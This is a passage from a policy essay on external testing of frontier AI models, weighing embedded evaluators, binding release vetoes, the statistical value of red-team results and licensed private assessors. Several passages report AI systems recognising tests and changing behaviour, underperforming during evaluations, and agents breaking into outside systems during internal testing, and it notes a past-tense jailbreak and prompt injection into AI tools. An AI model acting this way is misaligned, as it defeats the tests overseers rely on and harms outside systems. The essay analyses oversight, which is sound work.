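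OpenAI can also influence when findings appear. It gets Transluce's report before publication, and its September principles for assessors allow time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give companies this time so that attackers cannot exploit an unrepaired flaw. The delay is less justified for a finding about poor management, which an attacker could not use.

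Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides little outside scrutiny.

### Tests that expire and testers who are hard to find

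An approval is useful only while the test behind it still describes the product. Carmakers can use the same crash test for years, whereas two models beat UK AISI's Zero Energy range the first time anyone used it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, pointed out that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A certificate for the model alone would not account for the effect of that software.

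Products can also behave differently in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. American regulators had certified the cars, and researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model may learn to recognise a test even if its developers, unlike Volkswagen's engineers, never intended it to.

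Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons not to rely on testing the finished model. The other two are that a model can cause harm inside the company before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

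These arguments favour the bank model over the drug model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already somewhat resembles bank supervision, because it assesses companies rather than single models and is meant to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone is launching a product. But periodic reviews do not require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. A government could require both periodic reviews and approval before release, as it does with aircraft, whose makers need approval for a design and face factory inspections afterwards.

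Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is based on independent auditing in other industries. The developer makes specific safety claims, such as that training did not reward a model for undermining its developers, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This resembles the FDA's review of a company's evidence, but the evaluators can also look for evidence that the developer did not offer.

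All of these approaches need qualified people. American bank regulators employ thousands of examiners and can train more in well-established methods, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic. Few others outside the developers can test a frontier model properly, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. A strict cooling-off rule would make evaluators more independent but leave fewer of them. The federally funded laboratories proposed as assessors in the United States have staff without those ties, but they would still need experience with frontier models. The auditors whom developers promised to hire under the White House Accord will mostly come from the same small group. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

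## Should a testing body have binding authority? The arguments

People who argue over binding authority often have different powers in mind. A law could require developers to let officials examine a model but leave the release decision to the company, or it could also let officials delay or block the release. Several arguments in favour support only compelled access, while most of the objections concern the power to delay or block.

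### Companies can refuse, delay or withdraw

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) complains that AI companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. He argues that Americans would never tolerate this from other industries that could threaten safety, and he wants a law to keep any model that fails its review off the market. British testers have already run into the problem with voluntary testing. Fable 5 went on sale before they had finished testing it, and they did not see Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

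Supporters of voluntary testing reply that companies are already taking part. By May 2026 every major American frontier developer was doing so, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), though its list of five did not include Meta. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that month that the government could reach its goals without coercive power. Ball and Frazier also preferred a voluntary approach.

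A company that takes part in voluntary testing can still hand over a particular model late, or hand over an early version that behaves differently from the released product. A legal right of access would address this, and officials would not also need the power to block the release.

Access to models doesn't oblige anyone to act on the test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed its findings.

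### Whether a tester that needs goodwill softens its findings

A public institute that needs a company's permission for each test has a reason to soften its findings, because the company could refuse the next one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, makes a similar argument about private auditors, with fees in place of access. Under Illinois's law, AI companies pay the auditors they hire, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

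UK AISI's unflattering reports on OpenAI's models are the best evidence against this worry, but they come from one institute and cover one company over a few months.

Legal powers would reduce this pressure but not end it. American aviation and bank regulators had such powers and still deferred too much to the companies they oversaw. A right of access also doesn't protect testers from their own government. In the United States, government officials told CAISI to stop publishing.

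### Whether careful companies lose to careless ones

A developer that spends weeks on testing and more on improving safeguards may lose customers to a rival that does neither. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of skipping the tests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei but agrees with him on this point, and calls the current race between a few unregulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes.

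White House adviser David Sacks replied in September that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He also said in an interview that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks is right that Anthropic could slow down alone, but it would then lose business to companies that had not, which is the problem Amodei was describing.

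Amodei himself gives a better reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through competition. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If reputation worked that well for every practice, a law would be less urgent.

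The spread of embedded evaluators suggests that companies only partly match each other's voluntary commitments. Anthropic promised these evaluators employee-like access in September, and OpenAI followed two months later with narrower terms. Companies are probably more willing to copy practices that are easy to adopt than ones that could stop a launch.

### Whether governments improvise without a lawful procedure

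Officials who have no procedure for handling a dangerous model will still act if one frightens them. Bullock leaves open whether the June shutdown was wise, but objects that the government was caught by surprise, used powers designed for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. Sexton doubts that officials would have treated a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way. He says the government already has the standing veto over AI models that some people fear giving it.

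Bullock also argues that Congress should create the legal powers and start hiring well before a crisis, because a government can't build technical expertise in the days after one begins. Bullock would do this even though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety, because a later official could use the powers properly.

A new procedure doesn't abolish the old ones, which weakens this argument. If Congress let the Commerce Department block unsafe models and changed nothing else, the department would also keep its export controls and could use whichever power had fewer conditions. The fear that officials will improvise is therefore a reason for a statute that also restricts them, for example by making the new procedure the only lawful way to hold back a model on safety grounds.

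### Whether test science can support a legal verdict

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. Some error-prone models have scored about as well as more reliable ones, which suggests that certain harms appear only once a model is in use.

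Hardly any tests exist for some dangers. OpenAI has proposed that the American centre evaluate models for loss of control and for progress towards AI that improves itself. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that neither has an accepted method of measurement, and that OpenAI wants the centre to develop methods with the companies whose models it would evaluate.

Even experts can disagree about whether a model's answers are safe. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists judged the safety of AI models' answers about mental health. Their agreement scored between about 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper treats this as a reason for defining what is being measured more carefully, not for abandoning measurement. It also warns that companies may treat meeting any official reliability threshold as a formality.

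Amodei also once thought binding rules were premature. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic feared a law would create pointless duties and miss the real risks, so it supported disclosure laws instead. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for rules modelled on aviation, under which the government could block or reverse a release. But aviation rules depend on detailed safety standards, which AI still lacks. In the framework it published with the essay, Anthropic accepts that governments could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as evaluators gain experience.

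### Short tests, varied effort and models that notice

Outside testers often have very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that external evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt existing ones, build custom software for the model to work with, or repeat a test that failed.

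The results also depend on how hard the testers try and what they try. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A tester who didn't think of that might report that the model refused every harmful request.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that a model is either risky, giving a harmful answer to a share p of test prompts, or acceptable, giving one half as often. If the testers try n prompts and see no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the risky kind shrink by this factor:

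((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a well-known public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is one in 100, a clean result on all of them is strong evidence, because it cuts the odds to about 7% of what they were before the test. If p is one in 1,000, the odds fall only to 77%, and if p is one in 100,000, they barely change.

Running more prompts makes testers less likely to miss a harm, but rare harms require an impractical number. Reducing the chance of a miss to about 1% takes 458 prompts when the harm occurs in one in 100 prompts, about 4,600 when it occurs in one in 1,000, and about 460,000 when it occurs in one in 100,000. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for the rare, catastrophic ones that a release veto is mainly meant to prevent.

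Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. If a team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. Matching that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if the team would succeed just as often against a safe model as against a dangerous one, its result doesn't help distinguish between them.

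If a law treated a successful jailbreak as grounds for blocking a model, every model would fail, because UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A standard would need to measure something that differs between models, such as how long skilled testers take to break the safeguards or how much dangerous work they can do with the model afterwards.

Kaur also points out that when testers reproduce a harmful output, they prove that the model can produce it, whereas a clean result offers no comparable proof. Tests are therefore much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing it has none. This favours a law that lets officials object to a release after finding a specific danger over one that requires them to certify every model as safe.

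A clean result is even weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested. Transformer's article on the international report, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describes studies in which some models could tell they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The report also records experiments in which models underperformed during tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured how well models could distinguish test sessions from records of real work by the institute's own staff. This can show that a test is unrealistic, but not how a model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test.

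### An invented example: how many holds would be mistaken

An example with invented numbers shows how test errors would affect a regulator. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, and two are dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

On average, the test flags 1.6 of the two dangerous models and 1.8 of the 18 safe ones each year. If officials hold back every flagged model, they stop 3.4 models a year, and 53% of those are safe. They also miss an average of two dangerous models every five years.

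In general, if a share b of all models is dangerous, the test catches a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of safe models, then the share of flags that are correct is:

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Dangerous models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Share of holds that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 53% |
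| The test catches 95% of dangerous models | 1.90 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 49% |
| The test wrongly flags only 2% of safe models | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18% |
| Eight of the 20 models are dangerous | 6.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Only one model in five years is dangerous | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.98 | 93% |
| Officials hold a model only if two independent tests flag it | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 12% |

Catching more dangerous models hardly changes the share of holds that are mistaken. Reducing false alarms would lower it a great deal. The share also depends heavily on how many models are dangerous, which nobody knows. Holding a model only if it also fails a second test removes most of the mistaken holds but lets nearly twice as many dangerous models through. The second test would help less than the table suggests if both tests had the same flaw, such as being easy for a model to recognise.

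These errors matter much more for a veto than for compelled access. If officials can only examine a model, a false alarm means some meetings and perhaps a few more days of testing for the company, but if they can veto a release, it keeps a safe product off the market. If each hold lasted 60 days, the developers in the first row would lose 108 days of sales a year on safe models. Officials would also have trouble defending their decisions, because a model flagged by this test is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous.

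A veto can be worthwhile even if it often delays safe models. In the first row, holding every flagged model is worthwhile if releasing one dangerous model would do at least 1.1 times as much harm as delaying one safe model. In the row with one dangerous model in five years, the threshold is about 12 times, and a catastrophe would do far more harm than 12 delayed launches. The calculation assumes that holding a dangerous model prevents the harm, for instance because the company fixes the model in the meantime.

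A clean result also has some value. In the first row, 16.6 models pass, of which 0.4 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. A customer who treated a pass as a guarantee would be wrong about one in every 40 models that pass.

### Whether companies share more with a body that cannot punish them

Companies give testers much help that a law is unlikely to list, such as the custom engineering that OpenAI did for UK AISI. A company that feared a fine or a ban might supply only what the statute required, after its lawyers had checked it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress had a similar worry after the June shutdown.

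Banks must open their records to examiners who can fine them, which shows that access and the power to punish can go together. But bank records exist before an examiner asks for them, while a good test of an AI model often requires the developer's engineers to build something. A legal duty can more easily secure the model and documents than this kind of help.

The argument is also somewhat weaker now in the United States, because the June shutdown already gave companies a reason to be guarded with CAISI. A statute that limited how the government could use test findings might make companies more willing to share than they are now.

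### What delay costs, including to defenders

Carvao reports that Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, concedes that government agencies can take years to make decisions, while developers release models every few months. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it.

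Delaying a model's release can itself be dangerous for cybersecurity, because defenders could use the model to find software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Attackers often find such flaws first. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites CrowdStrike figures for 2025 showing that 42% of exploited vulnerabilities were weaponised before public disclosure.

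Defenders also have a limited head start. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, as UK AISI's summer tests suggested, withholding a closed model from everyone for two months would use up 29% to 50% of that lead.

The usual answer is to release a model in stages. Sexton wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get it first, while officials finish deciding on the public release, and the June 2026 executive order already allows something similar. This removes much of the harm from delay for large, well-known defenders. It does less for a small software company or a foreign hospital that isn't on the early-access list, and whoever draws up that list gains considerable power over the market.

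### Whether large companies would capture the rules, or politicians misuse them

When Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Sacks soon made that accusation. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected in October to an Anthropic-written bill that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

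Anthropic's June framework would partly address this concern by covering only developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, which would exempt most startups. It is unclear whether the October bill kept those conditions. Even with them, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that compulsory tests and audits can work like a "tollbooth" when a smaller company tries to join the frontier.

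Karpf wants regulation but doesn't want the leading company to design it, and he notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason for Congress to have its own experts, though it doesn't make the company's proposal wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the same concern about testing bodies that can update their own standards, because the most technically capable company will always be there to advise them. It recommends public notice and comment, with officials giving reasons for each change.

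Politicians could also misuse a veto. The James Madison Institute fears officials "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions", such as demanding to know why a model disagrees with federal policy. China's filing rules show the risk, since officials there use their power over releases largely to control political content. Even Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting, accepts that future administrations could abuse it.

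Amodei proposes to restrict the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A narrow list would keep honest officials from making political decisions and give courts a limit to enforce against dishonest ones. It would be less effective against an official who delayed a disfavoured company's model on the pretext of cyberattack risk, so courts would also need to see the test evidence. The June shutdown shows that officials can act arbitrarily without a special statute, but that is a poor reason to extend the statute beyond these four risks.

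### Whether foreign and downloadable models would escape

Opponents of strict rules often point to China, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he blocked Mark Warner's bill. If American officials delayed American models, customers could turn to Chinese ones. People can also download open-weight models from abroad, beyond any regulator's reach.

A law can reach foreign developers and discourage the use of untested models. Sexton's rules would apply to any company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, wherever it is based. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would bar unevaluated frontier models from government devices and stop agencies in sensitive areas from buying products that rely on them. Companies that sell to the government would then have a reason to avoid untested models, including free ones.

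Neither rule would stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model. A veto over American models would therefore only delay a dangerous ability, perhaps by four to seven months if the British estimate holds. The delay would mostly postpone the problem unless defenders had early access to the held model, in which case they could fix many flaws in that time.

Vetting could slow American developers enough for foreign rivals to catch up, depending on what the law delays. A company can keep working on its next model during a 30-day hold on sales, but not during a hold on training. This is one reason Amodei opposes a general pause, and he says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

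### Whether release is the right moment to test

Developers use new models themselves before selling them, and their staff may have relied on a model for months to write code or run experiments by the time a government tests it for release. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems during the companies' own testing, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins.

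OpenAI's blueprint partly accepts this objection. It warns that tests triggered by release may not show governments how abilities develop, and proposes periodic assessments of frontier developers that would include powerful models used internally. Amodei's November proposals go further and would place evaluators inside the companies and set "speed limits" to stop AI research from becoming fully automatic.

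A veto over release could even make this problem worse by widening the gap between what a developer has and what the public knows about. Blocking a model's sale may not stop its developer from using it. If the model is good at AI research, the company could use it during the hold to build a successor, while outside researchers and rival companies would have no chance to study the model.

However, internal use is much harder to define than a public release, which everyone can see. Engineers start using a model in small ways while it is still in training, and a rule that required a test before the first use would make it illegal to find out what the model can do. A workable rule would probably apply later, for example when the model gets access to the company's main code or starts to run experiments without supervision. Officials would still need someone inside the company, or a whistleblower,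 to tell them that this had happened.

Release can also be too early to make a final judgement about a model. *The Watchtower Imperative* points out that testing before release is occasional, while users and attackers keep changing what they do. It cites attacks that no test before release could have detected. CrowdStrike found that attackers inserted malicious instructions into working AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025.

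These objections show that a release test is not enough, but it is still useful for the risks that begin with release. An outsider can't use a model to design a weapon or attack a hospital until the company gives them access or someone steals the weights. Loss of control and automated research can begin inside the company, so guarding against them requires periodic inspection and perhaps a power to restrict internal use. Some American lawmakers have proposed such a power. According to Sexton, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model still in development.

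### Compelled access without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before release. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not block the launch. The developer would make the final decision and publish both the findings and its response.

This design suits the state of the science fairly well. Developers could no longer refuse a test, and a false alarm would do them little harm. The duty to publish would put pressure on a company that ignored a serious finding, because its customers would know about it, as would the court if someone later sued. But OpenAI leaves much of the detail on liability to lawmakers. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability as the backstop that would give the other duties consequences, and says the blueprint includes it only as a single principle.

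The design fails in the case that matters most, when testers find a grave danger and the company launches anyway. Officials would then have to do nothing or improvise, as they did in June. A narrow emergency power would let them hold the release. They would use it rarely, and only after testers had demonstrated a specific danger, so it would produce far fewer mistaken holds than a rule that stopped every flagged model.

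### A deadline after which release is allowed

OpenAI would also let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even if the cause was CAISI's lack of staff or equipment. This would protect companies from delays, but Congress could then weaken the system by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing any law.

The American centre faces this danger. Transformer puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and its staff at less than a third of UK AISI's.

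A rule that blocked release until testing was finished would punish companies for the government's understaffing. As a compromise, a law could allow one short extension of the testing deadline if the testers explained in writing what they had found and what they still needed to check. This would prevent extensions for offices that were merely behind schedule. The testing period should start only when the developer has handed over everything the testers need. Otherwise, a company could use up the time by answering questions slowly.

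### A tester that does not make the decision

Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test each model and that the government decide whether to block it. The tester could be a public agency or an authorised private organisation. Separating the two jobs makes sense because they need different skills. Testers can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack, but deciding whether its benefits justify that risk is a political judgement, so someone accountable to the public should make it.

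The separation may also protect the testers. A minister who has to make the decision openly has less reason to press the testers for a convenient result, though only if the testers can publish what they found. Companies might also be more open with testers who can't punish them. But they would lose that reason to be open if the testers passed every finding to the minister, who can punish them, so the law would have to say which findings must be passed on. These should include demonstrated dangers but need not include ordinary bugs that the company has already fixed.

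Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act delays enforcement and exposes it to politics by giving the commerce secretary the final decision. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department exists to promote economic growth. Another department would have its own interests, so requiring the decision-maker to give reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would help more than moving the decision.

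### Licensed private assessors

The House draft and the FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors licensed by the government. Sexton thinks these auditors might provide oversight without causing the United States to lose its lead in AI, and might be harder for the White House to interfere with. But the developers would pay the auditors, which could lead them to approve models without properly checking them, and the auditors would find it harder to get classified information about threats.

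Bullock thinks federal rules could prevent the race to the bottom that Illinois's law invites. Under the House draft, CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest, set minimum requirements for audits and revoke a bad auditor's licence. But Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The law might require the company to hire an auditor but leave it free to ignore the auditor's advice. Sexton adds that neither the House draft nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to decide whether a model should be blocked before its public release.

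A new private assessment industry is also probably not worth creating for only about five frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few to assess, a government-run service could be faster to set up and more independent. Private assessors would make more sense if the number of frontier developers grew, or if Congress refused to pay for enough public testers.

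If Congress chooses private assessors, who assigns them matters a great deal. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and they would be rated and assigned so that companies couldn't pick a lenient one. A public body could charge each developer a fee and use it to hire the assessor. Developers would still pay for the assessment, but assessors wouldn't lose business by reporting problems.
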